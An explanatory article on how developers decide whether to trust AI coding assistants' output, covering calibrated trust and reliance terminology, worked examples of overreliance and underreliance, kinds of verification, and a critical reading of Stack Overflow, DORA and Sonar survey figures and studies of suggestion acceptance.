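# How developers decide whether to trust AI-generated code: checking, documentation and blind acceptance

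## What is calibrated trust in a code suggestion?

An AI coding assistant uses a language model to propose code. The developer describes a task or starts typing, and the assistant suggests anything from the rest of a line to a change across dozens of files. Many suggestions are correct, but some look correct and fail because they call a function that does not exist, mishandle an unusual input or solve a slightly different problem. The developer has to decide which to keep. Their trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the suggestions are in each situation.

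Programmers faced a version of this decision long before language models. When they met an unfamiliar problem, they usually searched the web, found an answer on a forum such as Stack Overflow, and pasted in the code. That code had been written for a different program, and perhaps for an older version of the language. Developers had to work out whether it was correct at all and whether it was correct in their own program, often without the knowledge to write it themselves. Some never worked this out. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, connect the way novices handle AI code with an old habit, among people who aren't professional programmers, of tweaking code they only half understand until its output looks right.

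In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson warned that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) starts from this remark to ask whether developers can trust generated code or merely accept it. Nobody can follow Thompson's rule, because every program depends on compilers and libraries that other people wrote, but developers can choose how much to check code they didn't write. Answers on programming forums helped them judge this because they came with votes, a date and other people's corrections. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) reports that developers value this kind of crowd-sourced evidence and that assistants alone do not yet supply it. An assistant also fits its code to the file at hand, including the variable names, so a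 developer may skip adapting it and miss a chance to notice problems.

### Three ways the code arrives, and what accepting means

Inline completion is the oldest of the current forms. As the developer types, the assistant shows a suggested continuation in grey "ghost text" at the cursor. The developer accepts it with a keystroke, dismisses it by typing on, or accepts it and then edits it. This decision takes a moment and comes up many times a day. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, interviewed 17 developers in 2022 who used inline completion, mostly with GitHub Copilot.

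In a chat, the developer asks a question and gets an explanation that includes code. Accepting means copying the code into the project or pressing a button that inserts it. A developer may take four lines out of forty, or take the idea and retype it, so it is harder to say afterwards what they accepted. *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments* (Sergeyuk, Zakharov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 studies from 2022 to 2024 and found that completion and chat were the two dominant forms. Much of the older evidence on trust comes from these two forms.

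A coding agent carries out a whole task. It can inspect a project's files, change them, run commands and open a pull request, which is a proposed change that someone reviews before it joins the shared code. People therefore decide whether to accept its work at two stages. While the agent works, the developer may grant or refuse permission for single actions, such as running a command. When it has finished, someone, not necessarily the person who set the task, approves and merges the change. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, apply this section's terms to the second stage, where a reviewer can approve plausible code without enough scrutiny or reject a useful contribution despite sufficient evidence for it.

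In all three forms, developers can accept a suggestion without endorsing it. Developers in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* often treated suggestions as drafts. One developer interviewed by Wang and colleagues trusted Copilot while expecting that its code might not compile, because he could always go back and modify it. He trusted the tool to give him a useful starting point. That attitude is sensible, and it makes a raw count of acceptances hard to interpret.

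### Trust, reliance and calibration

The vocabulary comes from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in the journal *Human Factors*, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or keeping the suggested code. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a tool, but it doesn't determine whether they do. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Developers under a deadline also sometimes use code they have doubts about.

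Parasuraman and Riley had already described in 1997 how reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor the automation badly. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, commonly because of frequent false alarms. They also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without regard for the people left to do the rest of it. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

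Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. They add two properties that matter for code, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. A developer whose trust is highly specific might trust an assistant to write a loop over a list but distrust it on password handling. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of developers' security awareness, describes the opposite case, in which developers are as confident in security-sensitive logic as in boilerplate (routine, repetitive code). It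 partly blames interfaces that present a single best suggestion each time, as if all suggestions deserved equal belief.

Calibrated trust in the sense used from here on needs all of this. A developer who believes that an assistant is right 80% of the time, when it is, has the correct average. The average is little help in deciding about the suggestion on the screen. (Engineers also speak of calibrating a model's own confidence scores, which is a different matter.)

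### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

Reliance becomes measurable once someone knows which suggestions were right. Every decision then falls into one of four cells.

| | Developer accepts | Developer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Code is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Code is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) find that experiments on AI advice define overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. The two rates have different denominators, which are easy to mix up. The overreliance rate is the share of *incorrect* suggestions that the developer accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of *correct* suggestions that the developer rejects.

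Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and three developers each see all of them. Developer A accepts 76 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. Developer B accepts 70 right and 4 wrong. Developer C accepts 80 at random without reading any, which on average gives 64 right and 16 wrong.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 74% | 80% |
| Overreliance (of 20 wrong) | 70% | 20% | 80% |
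| Underreliance (of 80 right) | 5% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Wrong code among what was accepted | 16% | 5% | 20% |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 82 | 86 | 68 |

B makes only four more correct decisions than A, but the two make different mistakes. A accepts six more right suggestions than B, and also ten more wrong ones. B does better overall if accepting a wrong suggestion does more than 60% as much harm as accepting a right one does good. The harm may well be below that threshold for a throwaway script but will almost certainly be above it for code that handles payments, so the same pattern of acceptance can be reasonable in one project and reckless in another.

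C accepts 80% of the right code and 80% of the wrong code, so C does not distinguish between them, even though C's acceptance rate equals the assistant's accuracy and could pass for perfect calibration on a dashboard. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, using a yes-or-no decision. If an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time, between 33.3% and 100% of their decisions can be correct, depending on which advice they follow. With the numbers above, anyone who accepts 80 suggestions makes between 60 and 100 correct decisions, and accepting 80 at random gives 68 on average. Baltes and colleagues report that philosophers call trust at the right level "well-grounded" and trust that rests on good evidence "justified", and that a person can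 reach the right level by luck, as C does, and so have well-grounded trust that is not justified.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that judging reliance by outcomes alone, as the table does, leads to contradictions. For example, C would have made 80 correct decisions instead of 68 by accepting everything, which suggests that C relied on the assistant too little. But C also accepted 16 of the 20 wrong suggestions, which suggests that C relied on it too much. They propose measuring the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom separately from the loss from failing to recognise when it is the better guide. A rough version of this split, which assumes that a perfect judge could spot every error, attributes all 32 of C's mistakes to poor sorting, because C accepted 80 suggestions, which was the right number. A perfect judge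 who had to accept 90 suggestions, as A did, would still have accepted ten wrong ones, so ten of A's 18 mistakes come from accepting too much and the other eight from poor sorting. A might therefore do better just by being warier, whereas C has to start looking at the code.

Guo and colleagues also object that the table treats every error alike. A developer who accepts a flaw that no reasonable check would have revealed lands in the same cell as one who accepts code that plainly cannot run. Raees and Papangelis stress that the table also cannot show whether a person judged the advice or merely happened to agree with it. To tell the difference, researchers need a record of what the person would have decided alone. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decide first, then see the advice and may revise. Developers seldom write their own version before seeing ghost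 text, so for code the simple table is often the best that anyone can fill in.

### Why the acceptance rate and stated trust mislead

The acceptance rate is readily available to companies. GitHub, which makes Copilot, defines it as the percentage of suggestions that users accept, and reports it for inline completions. GitHub tells managers that a rising rate "suggests increasing trust and usefulness". That may be so, but a team that went from behaving like B to behaving like A would raise its rate from 74% to 90% while the number of wrong suggestions it accepted rose from 4 to 14. Because the rate counts right and wrong accepted code together, managers cannot use it to distinguish this change from an improvement in the tool.

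According to Baltes and colleagues, some software engineering papers, including some with co-authors at Microsoft, Google and Amazon, treat a high acceptance rate as trust. Baltes and colleagues object that time pressure, the task and the consequences of a mistake all affect acceptance independently of trust, and that many developers use assistants even though they say they distrust their accuracy. The field has generally used the word loosely. Of 2,670 papers in leading software engineering venues from 2022 to 2024, only 58 mentioned trust in the title or abstract, and few of those defined it.

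Asking developers how much they trust the tool does not fix the problem. A, B and C could all truthfully answer "it is right about four times in five", and their overreliance would still be 70%, 20% and 80%. Raees and Papangelis reach the same conclusion from the experiments they reviewed: high ratings of trust and confidence cannot be used to tell whether people rely on the advice appropriately. Their evidence is limited because 20 of the 22 studies used lay participants, many on tasks outside their expertise, but the argument from the table does not depend on it. Measuring calibration requires both how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output, a point *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes about lawyers who use AI. The two rates are 95% and 30% for A, 87.5% and 80% for B, and 80% and 20% for C.

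### Kinds of verification

The difference between B and C is verification, meaning any step a developer takes to find out whether a suggestion is correct. Scientists who program described their checks in their own words, and O'Brien and colleagues sorted these into twelve kinds. The list also works well for other developers.

- Reading the code tests whether its logic matches what the developer meant, provided the developer can follow it.
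- Drawing on domain knowledge or intuition tests whether the approach is plausible, often by comparison with what the developer would have written.
- Running the code tests whether it executes without an error on the input at hand.
- Inspecting the output, such as printed values or a log file, tests whether the result looks right for that input.
- Inspecting a plot or other visual output does the same by eye, and can expose a gross error that a column of numbers hides.
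- Running unit tests, small programs that compare the code's results with expected ones, tests the particular behaviours that somebody thought to write down.
- Comparing with a benchmark tests whether the code reproduces a result the developer already has.
- Working the mathematics by hand tests a formula on cases small enough to calculate.
- Consulting a reference, such as the official documentation or a published implementation, tests whether the functions in the code exist and behave as the code assumes.
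- Asking the assistant to explain its code tests whether the developer has understood it, but is weak evidence of correctness, since the model may repeat its own mistake.
- Asking another AI tests whether a second model agrees, which helps only so far as the two do not share the same error.
- Asking a colleague tests the code against knowledge that the developer may lack.

A general web search is useful alongside the reference check because it can show whether other people have used the same approach and what problems they ran into.

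Blind acceptance means using a suggestion without any of these steps. It is common in vibe coding, where people build software by conversation and read little or none of the code. Blind acceptance overlaps with overreliance, but either can occur without the other. Developer C blindly accepted 64 correct suggestions without harm. A developer who reads the code, runs it, sees a sensible result and keeps a suggestion with a hidden flaw has still overrelied on it under the definition above.

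Time spent on checking is an equally imperfect guide. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) proposes measuring "trust calibration time", the time between a suggestion appearing and the developer accepting, modifying or rejecting it, but warns against simply trying to shorten it. Quickly accepting a subtly faulty patch is a sign of overtrust. Ten minutes may be the right amount of time to confirm an assumption about missing data, but would mostly be wasted on a well-explained, low-risk edit.

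## How much do developers say they trust AI-generated code?

The most quoted figures on trust in AI code come from three surveys, run by the programming forum Stack Overflow, by a research team at Google and by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools. In 2025 and 2026, their headline figures for the share of developers who trust AI output were 4%, 24%, 29%, 33% and 87%. The figures differ mostly because the companies worded their questions differently and counted different answers as trust.

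The largest and most recent of the three is Stack Overflow (2026), which collected 30,903 responses from 169 countries and published the results in October 2026. Of the respondents, 14,304 answered a question about how much they trust what AI tools and agents produce for them at work.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" | 48.0% |
| "I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions" | 16.3% |
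| "I trust it for low-risk work tasks only" | 16.3% |
| "I do not trust it for most work tasks" | 12.3% |
| "I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions" | 6.6% |
| "Not sure / I do not use AI tools" | 0.5% |

Four in five respondents chose an answer that attaches a condition to their trust. In Lee and See's terms, their trust is specific, at least as they describe it, and the way they report using AI fits this. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% use AI to generate code in areas they already know, where they are well placed to judge it, and only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

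The two answers overlap, though. A developer who uses AI only for low-risk code that is easy to check could truthfully pick either, so the split between 48.0% and 16.3% doesn't show how many people take risk into account. Stack Overflow itself combines the answers when it writes that 48% trust AI only for "low risk, easily verifiable tasks", but the answer those people chose doesn't mention risk. It also requires only that they could easily verify the work, so it doesn't show whether they do.

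Respondents also rated how important it is that an AI answer cites its sources. Of 13,945 people, 52.1% called this very important, 26.5% important and 14.0% somewhat important, or 93% in all. A developer can value citations without ever opening one, so these ratings don't show how people verify AI answers, although Stack Overflow presents them that way. Stack Overflow found that a much smaller share, 16%, visit its site more often than before to check the source of an AI answer, which is closer to a measure of behaviour. The company has a commercial interest in the subject because it licenses its archive of "verified, technical knowledge" for use in AI products.

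### The jump from 31% to 87%

According to Stack Overflow, more than 87% of respondents had "some level of trust" in AI output in 2026, "a huge increase from 31% last year". It got this figure by adding up the four answers that begin "I trust it", which respondents couldn't choose a year earlier because the question was different. The older wording appears in Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024).

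| | Older question | 2026 question |
|---|---|---|
| What people rate | The accuracy of output from AI tools | Output from AI tools or AI agents |
| Answers on offer | A scale from high trust to distrust, with a neutral midpoint | Statements about when, or for which tasks, the person trusts it |
| Answers counted as trust | "Highly trust" and "somewhat trust" | Every answer that begins "I trust it" |

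A developer who thinks her assistant is often wrong, and so tests everything it writes, would have said no if asked in 2025 whether she trusted its accuracy. In 2026 the answer that describes her best is "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", so she now counts among the 87% even though her opinion and habits haven't changed. A developer who was neutral in 2025 has no neutral answer to choose in 2026 and will probably end up in the 87% too.

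In the 2026 answers, the share of respondents who trust AI depends on how trust is defined. It is 22.9% if trust means trusting AI for many tasks, and 6.6% if it has to extend to important decisions. Comparing the 22.9% with the 33% that Stack Overflow published for 2025 to show a collapse in trust would be as unsound as the comparison with 87%.

The starting figure of 31% is puzzling because it matches neither of the trust figures published for 2025, which were 29% and 33%. It does match the share of developers who *distrusted* AI accuracy in 2024, according to Shein (2025) in *Stack Overflow*.

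The survey's question about whether people view AI tools favourably is a better guide to how much opinion moved, and the answers to it changed far less. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that favourable views rose from 59.7% in 2025 to 62.0% in 2026, and unfavourable views from 20.4% to 21.5%. People may like a tool they have to check, so favourability isn't the same as trust, but it would be strange for trust to nearly triple in a year when general opinion of the same tools barely shifted.

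### Trust from 2023 to 2025

The older question gives a usable series, which ends in 2025. Prosus (2024), Stack Overflow's owner, reported that 43% of respondents were confident in the accuracy of AI tools in 2024, up one point from 2023. In 2025 that figure fell to 33%, while distrust rose from 31% to 46%.

Reports of Stack Overflow's 2025 survey give two figures for the share of developers who trust AI. *Stack Overflow Survey* (Waters, 2026) cites both, 33% from the results page and 29% from the company's blog. The blog post, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (Stack Overflow, 2025), describes a fall from 40% to 29%. The most likely explanation is that the post counts only people who "somewhat trust" AI. In 2024, 40.3% of respondents somewhat trusted AI and 2.7% highly trusted it, for a total of 43%. In 2025 the total was 33%, including about 3% who highly trusted it, which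 leaves roughly 30% who somewhat trusted it. Trust fell by 10 points using the totals (43% to 33%) and by 11 using the blog's figures (40% to 29%). Comparing 43% with 29% mixes the two measures and exaggerates the fall.

Nearly all of the fall was therefore among people who only somewhat trusted AI. The small share with high trust held steady. Among people learning to code, that share grew from 4.2% to 6.1%, while the share who somewhat trusted AI dropped from 44.9% to 31.3%. Stack Overflow suggests that a neutral option introduced in 2025 explains part of the change among learners, but the 2024 results already list "neither trust nor distrust", which 26.6% of all respondents chose.

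Stack Overflow blames the fall in trust on code that is nearly right. In 2025, 45% of respondents named "almost right, but not quite" solutions as their main frustration, and 66% said they were spending more time fixing such code. That explanation is plausible, but the tools respondents had in mind were also changing. By 2025, 31% of them used agents, which take on longer and harder tasks than completion tools. A developer could trust each kind of tool as much as before and still report less trust overall if more of their work now went to the kind they trusted less.

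### Google's DORA survey

In 2025, DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a team at Google Cloud, surveyed about 5,000 people who work in software, 90% of whom used AI at work, according to Global Finance's *Developers On AI*. Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) reports that 24% trusted AI "a great deal" (4%) or "a lot" (20%), 30% trusted it "a little" (23%) or "not at all" (7%), and the remaining 46% were in between.

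DORA's *Survey Questions* show that an earlier edition asked how much people had trusted the quality of AI-generated code in their development work over the last three months. This is easier to answer accurately than a question about AI output in general because it specifies code and a recent period. However, quality is a broader standard than accuracy, because code can give the right result and still be slow or hard to maintain.

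The answer scale affects the results more than the wording does. DORA's scale runs from "not at all" upwards, with "somewhat" in the middle, and has no options for degrees of distrust. Stack Overflow's older scale counted people who "somewhat" trusted AI as trusting it. If DORA counted its "somewhat" group too, its 2025 figure would be about 70% instead of 24%. If Stack Overflow's 87% with "some level of trust" includes anyone who trusts AI at least a little, DORA's comparable figure was already about 93% in 2025, a year before the supposed jump.

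The two surveys also differ on the trend. DORA had reported the same 24% in 2024, so high trust stayed flat in its results, while Stack Overflow's survey showed a ten-point fall in trust. These findings may be compatible, because DORA's 24% covers only people with firm trust, and Stack Overflow's most trusting group didn't shrink either.

### Sonar's 96% and 48%

In October 2025, Sonar surveyed 1,149 professionals who had used AI at work in the previous year. Its finding that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI code, yet only 48% always check it, is often cited as evidence that developers neglect verification. Both figures come from statements that respondents agreed or disagreed with, and Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) gives the full breakdown of answers. The second statement refers to committing code, which means recording it in the project's version history.

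| | "I trust that AI code is functionally correct" | "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it" |
|---|---|---|
| Completely agree | 4% | 48% |
| Somewhat agree | 25% | 27% |
| Neither | 23% | 11% |
| Somewhat disagree | 31% | 11% |
| Completely disagree | 17% | 3% |

The 96% includes everyone who didn't completely agree that AI code is correct, even the quarter of respondents who somewhat agreed and another quarter who had no view either way. Developers would be unlikely to completely agree that any code is correct, whoever wrote it. If we count those who somewhat agreed as trusting AI code, 29% trust it and 48% don't, which is close to the 33% and 46% that Stack Overflow found in the same year.

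The 48% figure is equally strict, because it leaves out another 27% who somewhat agreed that they always check, which presumably means that they usually do. Only 14% disagreed. Sonar and the press then reported the finding without these distinctions. Sonar (2026) headed its press release "Yet Only 48% Verify It", dropping the word "always". ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* then said that nearly half of developers don't check AI-generated code, and BetaNews' *Developers don't trust AI-generated code* changed "don't fully trust" to "do not trust".

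The contrast between the two numbers depends heavily on how strongly respondents had to agree with each statement for Sonar to count them. If any agreement counts, 71% of respondents don't affirm that they trust AI code and 75% say they always check it, so all the doubters could be among the checkers. Under Sonar's stricter threshold, at least 48% of respondents neither fully trust AI code nor firmly say they always check it. Some of them are surely careless. Others may be skipping the check on a throwaway prototype, which is reasonable, and the published answers don't separate the two groups.

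"Check" could also mean anything from glancing at the changed lines to running all the tests. Other answers in the same survey suggest that most developers do a fair amount of checking. Sonar found that 95% spend at least some effort reviewing, testing and correcting AI output, and 59% call that effort moderate or substantial. While 38% say reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's, 27% say it takes less. Most developers (61%) agree that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable.

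Sonar sells tools to address this problem. It calls itself "the trust and verification layer for AI code", and its report ends with a chapter promoting SonarQube, its main product. In that chapter, Sonar says developers who don't use SonarQube are 80% more likely to report that AI has made outages more frequent. The underlying shares are 7% of non-users and 4% of users, and companies that pay for a code checker probably differ from those that don't in other ways too.

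Later in 2026 Sonar published its *State of Code Developer Survey 2027*, which reports that AI writes 65% of committed code and that 76% of developers can't verify it fast enough. Respondents to the previous edition had put the share at 42% for 2025 and predicted 55% for 2026 and 65% for 2027, so by this measure it reached 65% a year earlier than they expected. The shares are developers' own estimates, and the previous edition asked about code that AI had "generated or significantly assisted", which includes a good deal that a person partly wrote. The 76% figure doesn't show how many developers let code through unchecked, because a team that can't keep up might either merge changes unread or leave a growing queue of them waiting for review.

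### Who answers, and what they are reporting

None of these percentages has a meaningful margin of error, because the surveys did not use random samples. In a random sample of 14,304 people, chance would shift a result by less than one point. Our World in Data, which charts Stack Overflow's figures on AI use, warns that frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. Sonar likewise appealed to its own users, and thanked them for taking part in its post *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

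This problem is probably growing for Stack Overflow. AI answers many of the questions that used to bring people to the site, and Stack Overflow reports that 64% now visit less for simple questions. The developers who rely on AI most may therefore be the least likely to come across the survey, which would make the results too sceptical. Responses fell from over 65,000 in 2024 to about 49,000 in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026. Even where the question stayed the same, some of the year-to-year change in answers may reflect who still takes part.

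None of the three surveys measured how reliable the respondents' AI-generated code was, and even a perfect sample would not fill that gap. The surveys therefore can't show whether developers' trust became better or worse calibrated when it fell from 43% to 33%. Developers may have expected too much of their tools before, which would make the fall a correction, or the tools may have improved in the meantime and deserved more trust.

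Baltes and colleagues pointed out that many developers use assistants whose accuracy they distrust. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 80% used AI tools, but a third or fewer trusted their accuracy. Sonar's statement about checking comes closer to behaviour than any question about trust, but the answers are still self-reported. Developers are expected to check code, so some respondents will have described what they intend to do, or what they do at their most careful. Researchers get more reliable answers by asking what someone did with a particular piece of code, and better ones still by watching them work.

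## What do developers judge a suggestion by?

Developers read a suggestion before they run it or look anything up, and they often decide within a few seconds whether to trust it. Sabouri, Eibl and colleagues (2025), in *Trust dynamics in AI-assisted development*, surveyed 29 developers about what makes suggested code trustworthy, then watched 10 developers work with an assistant. The developers most often judged a suggestion by whether they could understand it and whether it looked correct to them.

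The developers' definitions of trustworthy code did not match how they evaluated it. Sabouri and colleagues take this gap as a sign that developers lack support for evaluating code in real time. A developer may define trustworthy code as code that is correct and easy to maintain, but from a quick reading she can judge only whether it seems correct and whether she understands it.

In a study that observed ten developers, half of them students, participants kept only 52% of the original suggestions. They had initially accepted 82%, according to *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 35 user surveys. If both figures are shares of all suggestions, the developers later removed or changed more than a third of those they had accepted. All ten worked on projects of their own choosing, which makes the result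 more realistic than one from a set exercise.

The 30 reversals don't measure how many suggestions were wrong. A developer may delete a correct function because the design has changed, and some of the 52 suggestions that stayed may have been wrong. Developers who treat suggestions as drafts, as many did in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, may also accept code first and judge it afterwards.

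### Knowing the code in advance

How developers judge a suggestion depends on whether they already have code in mind. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers, 15 of them from academia, think aloud while using an early version of GitHub Copilot for 20 to 40 minutes each. They found two modes of use. In acceleration mode, programmers know what to write next and use the assistant to write it faster. In exploration mode, they are unsure how to proceed and use it to find options or a starting point.

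Barke and colleagues designed one task to bring out both modes. Participants first generated the Fibonacci sequence, which the researchers expected everyone to know how to do, and then plotted the first digits of its numbers with matplotlib, a charting library they didn't know well. For the chart, Copilot suggested this line:

`plt.hist(fib_first_digits, bins=range(0, 10))`

The line looks reasonable, but numbers that start with 9 don't get their own bar. `range(0, 10)` produces the numbers 0 to 9, which matplotlib uses as the edges of the bars. Ten edges make nine bars, so the last bar covers both 8 and 9.

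Suppose a developer in acceleration mode sees this line. She has made many such charts and was about to type something similar, perhaps with `range(1, 11)`. According to Barke and colleagues, programmers in this mode match patterns by eye, looking for expected control flow and familiar function names, and can accept a short suggestion in a fraction of a second. She can only check the line against what she expects to see. If she remembers that the edges must run one past the last digit, she notices the `10` and rejects the line. If she expects only a call to `plt.hist` with the digits in it, the line matches and she accepts it.

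A developer in exploration mode has no line of her own to compare a suggestion with. Barke and colleagues illustrate this with Emily, a fictional programmer based on sessions they observed. She opens a pane of up to ten alternatives and reads the first three. Because they have a similar structure and call the same functions, she concludes that Copilot has understood the task and that she can trust its suggestions. But two of the three contain the flawed line. The third correctly uses `bins=10, range=(0, 10)`, but a newcomer could easily think the difference is only a matter of style.

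Emily then runs the code and looks at the chart. Programmers in exploration mode often do this, because they work more slowly and check more. Fibonacci numbers start with low digits much more often than high ones, so the bars should shrink from left to right. In the flawed chart, the last bar rises again to about the height of the bar for 4. Someone who knew the expected pattern would notice this, but Emily could easily accept the chart.

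### Opinions of the tool

Developers also judge each suggestion partly by their existing opinion of the tool. Wang and colleagues asked their 17 interviewees to spend a week collecting moments when an assistant had satisfied, disappointed or surprised them, then discussed those moments with them. The researchers grouped the answers under three qualities taken from earlier research on trust.

The developers judged ability mostly by practical benefits such as time saved. One said they would consider giving up Copilot if it slowed their work down. Benevolence means that the tool seems to serve the developer's goals. The developers doubted this when suggestions cluttered the screen, or when they feared that accepting too many would weaken their "programming muscles". Integrity concerns how the tool works. One developer trusted Copilot more after reading that privacy laws applied to it, and another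 wanted to know how it ensured that its code respected copyright.

Of the three, only ability has much to do with whether the suggested code is correct, and time saved measures that only loosely. According to Vukovic and colleagues, a study of Copilot users by Ziegler and colleagues, with 2,631 survey responses, found that developers benefited from suggestions as a starting point, whether or not the suggestions were correct. *What Needs Attention?* (2025), a survey of 238 developers at GitHub and Microsoft, linked trust to a similar mix of the output's quality, its practical and educational value, and how well the tool keeps to the goals of the task. The survey measured how much trust developers reported, not which suggestions they accepted.

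The developers Wang and colleagues interviewed adjusted their trust to the task. One trusted Copilot for a proof of concept but not for production code. Another trusted it with "standard and common" tasks but not open-ended ones. Both adjustments are sensible, because a task's complexity affects how likely the code is to be right, while high stakes only make errors more serious.

Past experience shaped expectations too, and Wang and colleagues found that bad experiences weighed more heavily than good ones. One developer described the ratio as "three good recommendations to build trust versus one bad recommendation to lose trust". Taken literally, this means trust in a tool would grow if it were right more than 75% of the time and shrink if it were right less often. The same developer had found Copilot's multi-line suggestions unhelpful early on and stopped reading them. This saves time while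 the suggestions are bad, but a developer who never reads them won't find out when they improve. Some interviewees were also disappointed because they expected Copilot to be as reliable as IntelliSense, an older autocomplete tool that takes its suggestions directly from documentation.

Other evidence doesn't show the same effect of bad experiences. According to Vukovic and colleagues, Sabouri's team found that trust rose after good experiences but did not fall significantly after bad ones. Vukovic and colleagues also describe a diary study of 106 professionals by Butler and colleagues, in which regular use made developers find assistants more useful and enjoyable but didn't change how trustworthy they considered them. Wang and colleagues had asked for memorable moments, which may have brought out the most striking failures. Sabouri's team observed only ten people, so it could easily have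 missed a real effect. One bad suggestion may well outweigh several good ones for some developers, but these studies don't show that this is generally true.

Developers who have little experience with a tool can rely on other people's experience. For *It would work for me too* (2022), Cheng, Wang and colleagues interviewed 17 developers and held 11 design sessions. They found that developers use experiences shared in online communities to learn what AI tools can do, and use community signals to evaluate suggestions. The title's inference, that what worked for someone else would work for me, is sound if that person works on similar code with the same version of the tool, and weaker otherwise. People also probably post about dramatic successes and failures more often than about ordinary results. The same four researchers wrote this paper and the one by Wang and colleagues, each based on 17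 interviews, so the two may not be independent evidence.

Some signs of quality are even further removed from the code. *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (2025), a review of research on trust in language models for software engineering, reports that users treat the amount of institutional investment in a model as a sign of its trustworthiness. When Wang and colleagues showed 12 other developers a mock-up dashboard of usage statistics, one said they would depend on Copilot more if they saw a figure for time saved or productivity gained. Such a figure could raise trust without giving evidence that the accepted code was correct.

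### What predicts acceptance?

Usage logs let researchers study many more decisions than interviews do. Brown, D'Angelo and colleagues (2024) studied code completion at Google in *Identifying the Factors that Influence Trust in AI Code Completion*. Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if it was high quality, if they knew the programming language well and if they were used to AI suggestions. They were less likely to accept one that was long or appeared in a test file.

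*Mapping the Trust Terrain* reports that developers accepted multi-line suggestions more readily when making a large change than a small one, perhaps because someone making a small change has a clearer idea of what to write. This fits acceleration mode, in which a long suggestion has more chances to differ from the code the developer had in mind. Test files may be difficult for assistants because tests have narrow aims and follow local conventions. Yet Vukovic and colleagues report that in Khati and colleagues' survey of 25 specialists, trust was higher for generating tests (75%) than for generating or repairing code (53%). The results may differ because asking for a whole test is a different task from accepting completions while editing one.

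Figures from the software company ZoomInfo also suggest that developers prefer short suggestions. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites a trial there in which developers accepted about a third of Copilot's suggestions. Vukovic and colleagues report that the developers accepted only 20% of the suggested lines. If developers took each accepted suggestion whole, accepted suggestions were on average about half as long as rejected ones.

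*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) examined about 66,000 suggestions that 113 developers at a large technology company received over six months. It tested more than 50 features of the developers, projects and suggestions as predictors of acceptance. One of the best was the developer's recent acceptance rate. Developers who had accepted a larger share of suggestions in the past week were more likely to accept the next one. Neither the length of the individual suggestion nor its similarity to the code above it made a significant difference.

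Jiang and colleagues nevertheless conclude, from each developer's averages over the past week, that accepted suggestions are longer and that developers will wait for better code. Developers who typically received longer suggestions did accept more, but that doesn't show that any of them preferred a long suggestion to a short one, so it doesn't contradict Brown and colleagues.

The strongest predictor of whether developers accepted a suggestion was the version of the code editor, which the company said correlated with the version of the AI model. Developers accepted more suggestions in older versions. The company's explanation was that the model was trained on older code and became outdated as the editor and its libraries changed. If that is right, developers were responding to a real decline in quality. With only 113 developers, though, the version number may partly reflect who was using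 the editor or when.

Jiang and colleagues trained a small neural network on a dozen of these features, and it predicted 97.3% of decisions correctly. Their figures imply that developers accepted only about one suggestion in ten, so always predicting rejection would have scored about 90%. In a fairer test with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, where always predicting rejection would score 50%, the network scored 92.2%. It did so without using any information about the suggested code itself.

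Developers may still have read that code carefully. Jiang and colleagues point out that the most important factor is whether a suggestion matches what the developer intends, and that the logs don't show this when the suggestion appears. Some rejections also had little to do with the code. In feedback to the company, one developer mentioned rejecting suggestions because they were slow, and several mentioned rejecting them because they appeared too often. Counting every rejection of correct code as a misjudgement would therefore exaggerate how badly developers judge code.

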